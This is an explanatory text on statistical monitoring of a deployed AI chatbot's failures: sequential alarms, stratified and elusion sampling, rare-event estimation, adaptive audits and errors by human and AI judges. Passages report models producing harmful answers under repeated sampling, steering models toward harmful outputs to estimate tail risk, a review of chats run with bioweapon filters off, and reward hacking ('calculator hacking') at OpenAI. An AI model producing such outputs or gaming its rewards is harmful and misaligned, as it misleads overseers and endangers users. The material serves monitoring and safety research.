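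Several papers try to shorten the delay before an alarm by adding cheap AI labels to a few human ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave their monitor one correct label and 15 AI labels at each step, and used the correct labels to remove the AI's bias. A question-answering model's average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using the correct labels alone.

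That is a modest gain, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Part of the delay occurs because the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors keeps the average low after the error rate rises.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that checks weekly batches of production traffic in a similar way. Its guarantee holds only if each batch has enough labels for the estimate to roughly follow a bell curve. With 115 readings a week and a failure rate of 1%, the invented company would find about one failure per batch, which is probably too few.

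A company may also want to watch several groups of customers at once. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining separate bets on each group. Multiplying the sceptic's winnings across groups works well if most groups have a problem, but if only a few do, her losses on the others outweigh her winnings on those few. In a simulation with 250 groups, of which 1% had a problem, multiplying had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps. Averaging the winnings worked much better in that case, but was slower than multiplying when 75% of the groups had a problem. Putting half the money on each method came close to the better one in both cases.

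Companies also change their systems while repeatedly checking them. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that a guarantee about one configuration, checked once, gives no valid alarm in this situation. It instead tests the broader claim that every version in use has kept its error rate within the promised limit.

The choice of claim also determines which changes raise an alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit-risk models with a test that raises an alarm only if the relation between the model's scores and defaults changes, not if defaults rise generally. A company that wants to know whether customers are getting worse replies should choose a claim about failures, because a test for any change in the replies would also raise an alarm after a harmless change of style.

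Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, give the strongest warning about these methods. They monitored a system that kept correcting its own forecasts of things such as weather, electricity use and traffic. The monitor relied on the assumption that the order of the forecast errors carried no information. If that were true, at most about seven of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did.

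Some of those real streams may have changed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the full system also gave alarms in all 60 runs on simulated data that contained no change. When the researchers fed independent random numbers to the monitor alone, it gave an alarm in at most one run of 60. The monitor was therefore working, but the errors it received did not meet its assumption. In one weather series, its alarms triggered a correction that made the forecast error at one point 12 times as large.

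The company's random readings would come much closer to meeting the assumption, but they could still break it. In an earlier example, weekend replies failed at 1.6% and weekday replies at 0.8%. A sceptic who bets against a rate of 1% would tend to win on weekends, even though the overall rate was exactly 1%. Shuffling each week's readings before betting removes this pattern. Shuffling can't fix the worse problem of a fixed-interval sample that lines up with a cycle in the log. Han and Qu recommend running any such monitor on data without a problem and reporting how often it raises an alarm.

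### Extra readings after a change

A fixed schedule of readings doesn't account for changes in the risk of new failures over time. Xie lists model updates, new kinds of prompts and changes in the user population among the reasons a system's behaviour may shift. At OpenAI, both calculator hacking and the growing number of goblin mentions became noticeable with GPT-5.1. A company usually knows when it installs a new model or rewrites the model's instructions, so it can read more replies in the following days.

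Suppose an update raises the invented company's failure rate to 3%. On the normal schedule, the cumulative sum with a threshold of 216 points would take 17 days to raise an alarm, and by then about 1,150 extra failures would have reached customers. If the reviewers instead read 170 random replies each day after the update and applied Wald's test, they would typically detect the increase on the second day, after about 130 extra failures.

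These tests add their own false alarms. With ten updates a year and a 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Allowing only 0.5% per update keeps the yearly risk at about 5%, but when the rate is 3%, it raises the average test length from 180 readings to about 340. If the update is harmless, the test takes about 245 readings, so ten harmless updates would add roughly 2,450 to the 6,000 readings the company already does in a year.

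New user groups need extra readings because the normal sample may include too few of their replies to reveal a problem. Suppose a company opens its chatbot to business customers who receive 2% of its replies, and the normal schedule includes about ten of those replies a month. Even if 10% of them fail, the overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.18%, and there is a 35% chance that the month's sample contains no failures from the new group. Reading 100 of the group's replies in the first week would reveal about ten failures.

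Li found a similar effect when quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline at any sampling rate tested, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

The company should draw the extra replies at random from those sent after the change and record their inclusion probabilities. It can then use these replies in its monthly estimate, which it could not do with replies found by an adaptive search for weak spots.

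Event-triggered reading can't replace the regular schedule, because some changes come without notice. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, or customers may start asking about a new law. Only the regular readings can then reveal the problem, and their frequency limits how soon they can do so. In Li's experiments, the monitor took about 830 outputs to detect a stricter judge when it re-scored one labelled item for every 20 outputs, and about 430 when it re-scored one for every five.

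### No agreed schedule

Nobody has settled how often a company should check its system or what should trigger an extra check. Rao and colleagues at NIST reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants, who asked "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also asked whether the schedule should depend on time, events or both. The literature also leaves open when a company can stop evaluating a model.

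A company has to know its normal failure rate to set up a control chart. For the cumulative sum and Wald's test, it also has to choose a rate that it considers unacceptable. Rao and colleagues list both rates among the field's gaps. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Statistics can't determine the unacceptable rate, because whether a rise from 1% to 3% justifies stopping a system depends on how a failure affects the person who receives it.

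Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring and follow a documented plan. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The article doesn't specify a sampling rate, sample size, acceptable number of false alarms or maximum delay, so companies must choose these themselves. It would cover a tool that screens job applicants, but probably not the invented company's customer-service chatbot.

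The Act normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death or a widespread incident. But the period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider whose sampling takes six months to reveal a problem can still meet the deadline.

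## Combining random and targeted reading

Reviewers with time for 500 replies a month can combine targeted and random reading by giving more suspicious replies a higher chance of selection, then drawing at random using those chances. If every reply has a known chance above zero, they can count each failure they find as 1 divided by its chance of selection and add up the results (the Horvitz–Thompson method). The sum is an unbiased estimate of the number of failures in the whole log. A bad guess about where the failures are will make the estimate less precise, but it won't make it too high or too low on average.

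### Splitting 500 readings

The simplest design of this kind is *stratified sampling*, in which the company divides its log into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The obvious strata here are the 2,000 flagged replies and the 98,000 unflagged ones.

Neyman allocation gives each stratum a share of the readings proportional to N × S, where N is the number of replies in the stratum and S is the standard deviation within it. For a failure rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)). This allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total for a fixed number of readings.

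| | Flagged | Unflagged remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Replies (N) | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Failure rate (p) | 27.05% | 0.468% |
| Standard deviation (S) | 0.444 | 0.068 |
| N × S | 888 | 6,691 |
| Readings out of 500 | 59 | 441 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 34 | 1 in 222 |
| Failures found, on average | 16 | 2 |
| Estimated failures, on average | 541 | 459 |

The standard error is 0.34 percentage points, down from 0.45 with a simple random sample. A simple random sample would need about 860 readings to match that.

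Unflagged replies get 88% of the readings, even though failures are scarce among them, because an error of one percentage point in their failure rate changes the estimated total by 980 failures. The same error in the flagged rate changes it by only 20. Reading all 2,000 flagged replies on top of the 441 unflagged ones would only lower the standard error from 0.34 to 0.32.

The calculation uses failure rates that the company doesn't know in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. If the company believed that only 0.1% of unflagged replies were failures, it would read 111 flagged replies and 389 unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 0.35.

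A team that also wants to fix known failures may prefer a different split.

| Readings | Failures found, on average | Standard error, percentage points | Chance of finding a wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 500 | 5 | 0.45 | 87% |
| 59 flagged, 441 unflagged | 18 | 0.34 | 84% |
| 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | 69 | 0.43 | 68% |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 109 | 0.67 | 47% |
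| 500 flagged, none unflagged | 135 | No estimate | 25% |

An even split finds nearly 14 times as many failures as the simple random sample and gives a slightly more precise estimate. But it is much less likely to discover the wrong deadlines, because almost all of them are in unflagged replies. Even the most precise split is slightly less likely to discover them than a simple random sample. If fixing refund promises is urgent, the company would do better to add time for reading flagged replies than to take it from the unflagged ones.

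### Sampling what the filter discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must find the relevant documents in a collection too large to read. Software picks out likely candidates, and the lawyers read those. An *elusion test* then takes a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. The 441 unflagged readings are an elusion test of the company's flag.

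Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, work out what such a test can guarantee. They prove that labels from the selected items alone give no useful limit on what the filter missed. A random sample of the discarded items does give a limit, however the filter works. If reviewers read n discarded items and find nothing relevant, an exact form of the rule of three limits the missed items, with 95% confidence, to this share of the whole collection:

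p₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

Here p₀ is the share of the collection that the filter discarded, which is 0.98 for the company. If 441 readings revealed no failures, the limit would be 0.66% of the log, or about 660 missed failures. If they revealed two, which is more typical, the limit would be about 1,400.

A more sophisticated audit cannot do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits that choose each item based on earlier results and may also label every selected item. To rule out m missed items with high probability when there are none, even these audits must read a number of discarded items roughly proportional to the size of the discarded pile divided by m. The company would need about 2,900 clean readings, or nearly six months of work, to rule out 100 missed failures.

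A low elusion rate can be misleading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that if 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the search may still have missed half of the relevant items. The company's flag misses nearly that share, 46% of all failures.

The company has to finalize the flag before reading the sample. If the reviewers find two wrong deadlines among the 441 replies and the company extends its flag to catch them, the same 441 replies will show no misses, even if the new flag matches only those two replies word for word. The company needs a fresh sample to test the new flag. The guarantee also assumes that the reviewers label every reply correctly.

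A review at Anthropic relied mainly on what a model had flagged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company ran a model over every message people sent during the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

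The 30 random readings are consistent with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378 from red-teaming, at 95% confidence. But all 92 transcripts had been flagged, so reading them can't show how many harmful conversations the model missed. A plain elusion test, which randomly samples unflagged conversations, would not have answered that question either. Even if 3,000 chats sampled from 133 million were all harmless, there could still be about 133,000 harmful ones. If the model also scored each transcript, Anthropic could learn more by sampling heavily just below the threshold for a flag and lightly everywhere else.

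### Giving each output its own chance

If the company has a suspicion score for every reply, it no longer needs strata and can give each reply its own chance of selection. For the most precise estimate, that chance should be roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the reply's predicted probability of failure. A reply with a predicted risk of 25% should therefore be only about nine times as likely to be sampled as one with a risk of 0.25%, although its risk is 100 times as high.

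Reviewers who trust the score too much can get a terrible estimate even from an unbiased design. For example, the company might read 490 flagged replies and only ten unflagged ones, giving each unflagged reply a 1 in 9,800 chance of selection. In about 95 months out of 100, the ten unflagged replies would contain no failures, and the company would estimate a total of about 541. In the other months, a single unflagged failure would count as 9,800 and push the estimate above 10,000. The estimates would average out to the correct 1,000, but no single month's estimate would be close to it.

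The usual formula can greatly underestimate the standard error. When a month's sample contains no unflagged failures, the formula treats the unflagged failure rate as exactly zero and gives a standard error of about 35 failures. The true standard error is about 2,100 failures, almost five times that of a simple random sample.

If reviewers discard a surprising failure as a fluke because it has a huge weight, or reduce that weight, their estimate will be too low on average. They also lose their only evidence that the score missed something. It is better to set a minimum chance of being picked before the draw. If the company picks 250 replies at random from the whole log and uses suspicion only to pick the other 250, every reply has at least a 1 in 400 chance of being picked, and no failure can count as more than 400.

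Tax authorities have to make the same compromise. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses audits both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, treat the two aims as a single problem. Their method favours returns with a large predicted recovery but keeps enough randomness for an unbiased estimate of the total. On IRS data, it recovered about as much as methods designed only to recover money. The two aims probably conflict less in tax than in the company's log, because a few large underpayments can make up much of the tax gap, while each bad reply counts as one failure.

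### Estimating outputs too rare to find in a log

Some failures are so rare that no affordable sample of a log would contain one. Researchers who can run the model themselves may still be able to estimate how often it would produce such a failure in response to a given prompt. *Importance sampling* does this by applying unequal chances to the replies a model could write. The researchers alter the model so that it fails more often, generate replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

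Estimated probability of failure = (1/n) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x), summed over the n generated replies

Here p(x) is the probability that the real model writes reply x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the real model writes a certain bad reply once in 100,000 attempts and the altered one writes it once in 100, each appearance counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

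In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted models' internal activations towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that testing each request once can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness.

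The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues can also blend the real model's probabilities into the altered model's at each step, so that every reply the real model could write has some chance of being sampled. The company's 1 in 400 minimum serves the same purpose.

That protection matters because an altered model may specialise in one way of failing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if the altered model hardly ever writes some bad replies that the real model does produce, those replies receive very large weights when they appear, which is the same problem as with the ten unflagged readings. Their method adjusts the model's parameters to make the failure more common and penalises moving too far from the original model.

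For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. The events in that test were easy to verify, such as whether particular words appeared. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16). Estimates this accurate can distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters.

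Importance sampling can also fail by finding no examples of the output being sought. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often very small models would produce a particular word or word fragment on random inputs, at rates as low as one in a billion. They allowed 65,536 model runs per estimate and used about 4.3 billion runs to obtain the true rates. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations.

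But Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often returned exactly zero because its search never found an input that triggered them. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. An auditor worried about missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer overestimates, but they could cause more false alarms than a small team can investigate.

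Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not alter the model. They have it write many replies in parallel and pause at set points. At each pause, they group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end badly. They then copy replies in groups with few and drop some from groups with many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever rule they use for sorting.

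A poor sorting rule can still waste effort. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Using the best sorting rule was equivalent to taking 2.2 times as many ordinary samples. Two other rules were worse than not sorting: sorting only by how toxic the unfinished text already looked was equivalent to taking 0.38 times as many samples, and sorting randomly was equivalent to taking 0.18 times as many.

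Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of a failure broadens after sampling, as it does when a company discovers a new kind of failure. They lowered the toxicity threshold until failures were between six and seven times as common. Two methods that had tuned their sampling to the original definition then gave estimates about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 15% of the reference value because it had kept some replies from every group.

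Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test prompt the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Only the riskiest prompts matter for the forecast. If Q(n) is the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n the researchers expect a straight line:

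−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b ln n

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release. In tests on attempts to obtain dangerous information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Ten prompts are a small basis for a forecast, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which prompts are in the test. They also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't account for users starting to ask for something new. They checked deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go far beyond their evidence.

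None of these methods replaces reading outputs to find unanticipated failures, because somebody has to define a failure before a judge can recognise it or a model can be steered towards it. The invented company could use importance sampling to estimate how often a given question would produce a wrong deadline, but it would first have to discover the wrong deadlines.

### Searching freely for a weak spot

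Expert testers often choose each case after seeing the last result and stop when they feel they have learned enough. Nobody can say what chance each case had of selection, so the sample can't support an estimate of the average failure rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such a search can establish. They set up two opposed claims:

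- **The model's claim:** the system meets a required standard in every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the total, such as 5%.
- **The auditor's claim:** within a set budget of cases, the auditor's search will settle on a group in which the system falls below the standard.

The auditor bets against the claim that the model has no weak group. For each bet, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and checks the result. The winnings form an e-process, so the auditor can switch groups or stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above its limit. If the winnings grow large enough, the auditor can conclude that a weak group exists.

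In the company's log, questions about returns might account for 5,000 replies, including all 400 wrong deadlines and no other failures. The failure rate in that group would be 8%. If the standard allowed a rate of at most 2%, an auditor who suspected this group from the start and bet on a rate of 8% would need between 57 and 83 readings on average to turn $1 into $20. The auditor would then have strong evidence that the group failed the standard, but would not know that the failure rate for the whole log was 1%.

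A system can also perform well on average but poorly on some groups of cases. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on an AI system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories, although it was not given the categories.

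A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The system passes when the evidence goes against the auditor's claim, but the auditor may have searched poorly. In simulations with known weak groups, fixed search plans often passed systems they should have failed. A pass means that the system has no weak group only if the auditor is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a weak group exists, the search eventually settles on a group that falls below the standard. Even then, the proof applies only as the budget grows without limit.

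An expert's hunches alone don't guarantee this kind of consistency. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining them with a method that learns from data. Their simplest example is to sample at random and fit a model of where the system fails. Random reading can therefore help find failures that an expert wouldn't think to look for.

Even a perfect search would miss some problems that matter. If the 400 wrong deadlines were spread evenly over every kind of question, each kind would have a failure rate of about 1%, and the system would rightly pass a 2% standard even though customers would still receive 400 wrong deadlines a month.

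### Errors that a selection step concentrates

Random sampling can also mislead reviewers if they sample from a different population than the outputs people receive. Another company's system might write 50 drafts of each reply and send the one that a scoring model rates highest. Suppose one draft in 100 makes an extravagant promise, and the scoring model always rates those drafts above the others. Reviewers would find such promises in about 1% of a random sample of drafts, but about 40% of customers would receive one, because that is the chance that at least one of 50 drafts contains one.

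In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove a general version of this result for research in which a model predicts how well candidate materials or designs will perform. If the model greatly overrates a share p of candidates, and researchers pick the highest-rated of N, the chance of picking an overrated one can be as high as roughly N × p, up to a maximum of 1. Even a model that is extremely accurate on average can give the worst possible candidate the highest rating.

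The proposed remedy is to repeat the selection many times and check only the outputs it picks. If a company picks each reply from 50 drafts, reading 59 sent replies and finding none bad would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of sent replies were bad. To reach the same conclusion from random drafts, reviewers would have to show that fewer than about one draft in 1,000 was bad, because the selection might pick a bad draft whenever there is one. They would need to read about 3,000 drafts and find none bad.

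Ma and Zhao tested a related audit on three design problems for which they knew every correct answer. After 120 rounds of checking, the audit's results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the models' selections performed. For R², a standard measure of average accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33 in some settings.

The original invented company doesn't have this problem as long as it samples from the replies it sent. It could create the problem later by turning the replies that customers rated highest into templates. Customers may welcome a deadline that is wrongly generous, so such errors could be far more common among the templates than in the log. The reviewers should draw a separate random sample from the templates before the company uses them.

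## Errors made by reviewers and AI judges

A random sample can still give the wrong failure rate if the people or models that label the outputs make mistakes. Labeling more outputs doesn't fix this, because they make the same kinds of mistakes on the extra ones.

### How wrong labels change a rate

A human or AI judge, like a medical test, has a sensitivity (the share of failures it marks) and a specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it passes). Suppose the invented company runs an AI judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on all 100,000 replies.

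| | Failures | Acceptable | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the judge | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Passed by the judge | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| All replies | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The judge marks 2.88% of replies as failures, almost three times the true failure rate of 1%, and about 69% of the replies it marks are acceptable. Acceptable replies outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so even if the judge wrongly marks only 2% of them, they outnumber the failures it marks correctly.

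If the company knows the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), it can work backwards to the true rate. Call the true rate θ and the share of replies that the judge marks p. The judge marks a share Se of the failures and a share 1 − Sp of the acceptable replies, so

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

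θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the company this is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%. But the company has to estimate the judge's error rates, and a small error in the estimated specificity can make the result badly wrong. The table shows what the same 2.88% becomes under different assumed error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 1.00% |
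| 80% | 98% | 1.13% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 0.43% |
| 90% | 97% | −0.14% |

A ten-percentage-point error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less than a half-point error in specificity. People would have to check about 3,000 acceptable replies, or six months of the company's reading, to measure a specificity of 98% to within half a point with 95% confidence.

The correction works better for common things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, used it to estimate how often items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers had GPT-5.4 label 65,704 pairs and checked its accuracy on 164 pairs with known answers. It correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, which would make the method useless for measuring a failure rate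 of 1%. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

### What rarity does to human readers

People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for targets missed 7% of them when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

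Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that radiologists and baggage screeners are also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. Three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which is close to the error rate in the company's log, where four replies in every 1,000 have a wrong deadline.

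A random sample of outputs creates the same conditions. If 1% of outputs were failures and the company's reviewers missed 30% of them but made no other mistakes, their estimate would average 0.7%, however carefully the company drew the sample. The experiments mostly tested visual search, so the miss rate for reading text could be quite different, but there is no obvious reason to expect reviewers to stay alert after passing 99 replies in a row.

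People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or pay less attention to things that resemble it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. In experiments reviewed by Becker and colleagues, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing them where they hadn't looked made no difference to it. Asking people which item most resembled the target did eliminate it, but the effect returned when they then had to decide whether that item was the target. The company could still try a version of this, in which a reviewer picks the most doubtful reply in each batch of 20 and someone else checks those 25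 replies a month against the facts.

Rarity can also make people too strict. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Their judgments shifted similarly when they decided whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

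Reviewers could hide an improvement if they start marking acceptable replies as failures. Suppose a company fixes most of its system's problems, and the true failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. If its reviewers start marking 0.5% of acceptable replies as failures, such as polite ones that vaguely mention a refund, they will report a rate of 0.7%. The reported rate will have fallen by only 30%, although actual failures fell by 80%.

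The two effects push the estimate in opposite directions, and the company can't tell from the reviewers' ordinary verdicts which is larger. It needs some replies for which it already knows the correct verdict.

### Planted failures

The company could mix old failures into the reviewers' queue without saying which they are. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

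Planting may also help people find real targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect and only one worked. They inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either as a block in which half contained a target or as planted targets scattered among the rest. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

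Planting errors has a serious limitation when the goal is to find unanticipated failures. When the students had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew attention to similar-looking items but did not make people inspect more items overall. If the company planted only refund promises, its reviewers would probably get better at noticing those but might get no better at noticing wrong deadlines. The company should therefore plant many kinds of error, including some that the system has never made.

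Suppose the company replaces 25 of the 500 replies it reviews each month with planted failures. If a reviewer catches 20 of them, her estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a standard error of eight percentage points. After four months, the standard error would fall to four points. Reading 475 random replies instead of 500 raises the standard error of the estimated failure rate only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.46 points.

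The company must exclude the planted replies from its estimate of the failure rate. It should also plant some borderline replies that it has judged acceptable, and repeat them over the months to see whether reviewers are getting stricter. The main weakness of this method is that somebody has already recognised each planted failure, so planted failures are probably easier to spot than the ones reviewers miss.

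### Reading outputs twice

When two people review the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts, the overlap between the failures they find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. Suppose two reviewers read the same 6,000 replies and each finds 42 failures, 29 of which are the same. The second reviewer found 29 of the first one's 42 failures, or 69%, so her 42 are probably about 69% of the total. That gives an estimate of 61 failures. The reviewers found 55 between them, so they both missed an estimated six.

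This assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook wrong deadlines, the estimate will be too low.

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which it didn't. The two searchers in the Wolfe study worked together, however, so it was a poor test of independent reading. Double reading is also expensive, and the company could have the second reviewers read new replies instead. That would make it more likely to sample a rare failure, but the company wouldn't learn what its reviewers overlook.

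### Using people to check an AI judge

An AI judge can label every output in the log, so people no longer have to do all the labelling themselves. They can instead read a random subset and find out how wrong the judge is. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine the two sets of labels:

Estimated failure rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of the log that the judge marks as failures, and m is the number of outputs that people read. For each of these outputs, ŷⱼ is the judge's label and yⱼ is the human label, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output. The sum measures how much the judge's labels overstate the failure rate, without requiring separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

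Suppose the judge marks 2.88% of the replies in the company's log as failures. In a random sample of 500 replies, it marks 14 and the reviewers find five failures. The judge overcounted by nine in 500, or 1.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 2.88% − 1.8% = 1.08%.

The estimate is unbiased, but for rare failures it can be worse than ignoring the judge. In another month, the judge might by chance mark 20 of the 500 replies, and the corrected rate would be −0.12%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with a tuned version that gives the judge less influence:

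Estimated failure rate = human rate + λ × (p̂ − judge's rate in the human-read subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for this judge is about 0.31, which would give estimates of 1.02% and 0.65% for the two months above. The company should choose λ from an earlier month's labels, because the proof that the estimate is unbiased requires a λ that doesn't depend on the current month's labels.

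The table compares the methods for the invented judge, using Chen and colleagues' variance formulas for all but the last row. Each method uses 500 human readings.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human readings alone | 0.45 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.73 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.64 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.38 |
| Stratified sample of 150 marked and 350 passed replies | 0.20 |

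With tuning, the judge adds as much precision as about 190 extra human readings a month. The company would gain much more by using the judge's verdicts to stratify the outputs before drawing the sample. A simple random sample would need about 2,500 readings to match the precision of the stratified one, though this figure depends on the judge catching 90% of all failures.

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. If reviewers miss 30% of failures, the corrected rate will be about 0.7% instead of 1%, even if the judge caught the failures they missed. The company can have a second person read the replies where the judge and the reviewer disagree, about ten in 500. That person should also read some replies that both passed, or nobody will find the failures that both missed.

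### Which correction to trust

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examined when a corrected AI judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and human labels alone were more precise than every corrected judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to improve precision. These results are for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples.

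The requirement is much harder to meet when failures are rare. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would have to be right more than 99% of the time to be worth using at a 1% failure rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the human-labelled examples have a different failure rate from the log, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose the company checks its judge on a curated set in which half of the replies are failures. The judge marks 46% of them as failures, so it seems to understate the rate by four points. Prediction-powered inference would add those four points to the 2.88% that the judge marks in the log and give 6.88%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%.

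However, the judge's error rates may well differ between a curated set and the log, because people tend to choose clear failures as examples. A fresh random sample from the log requires neither assumption.

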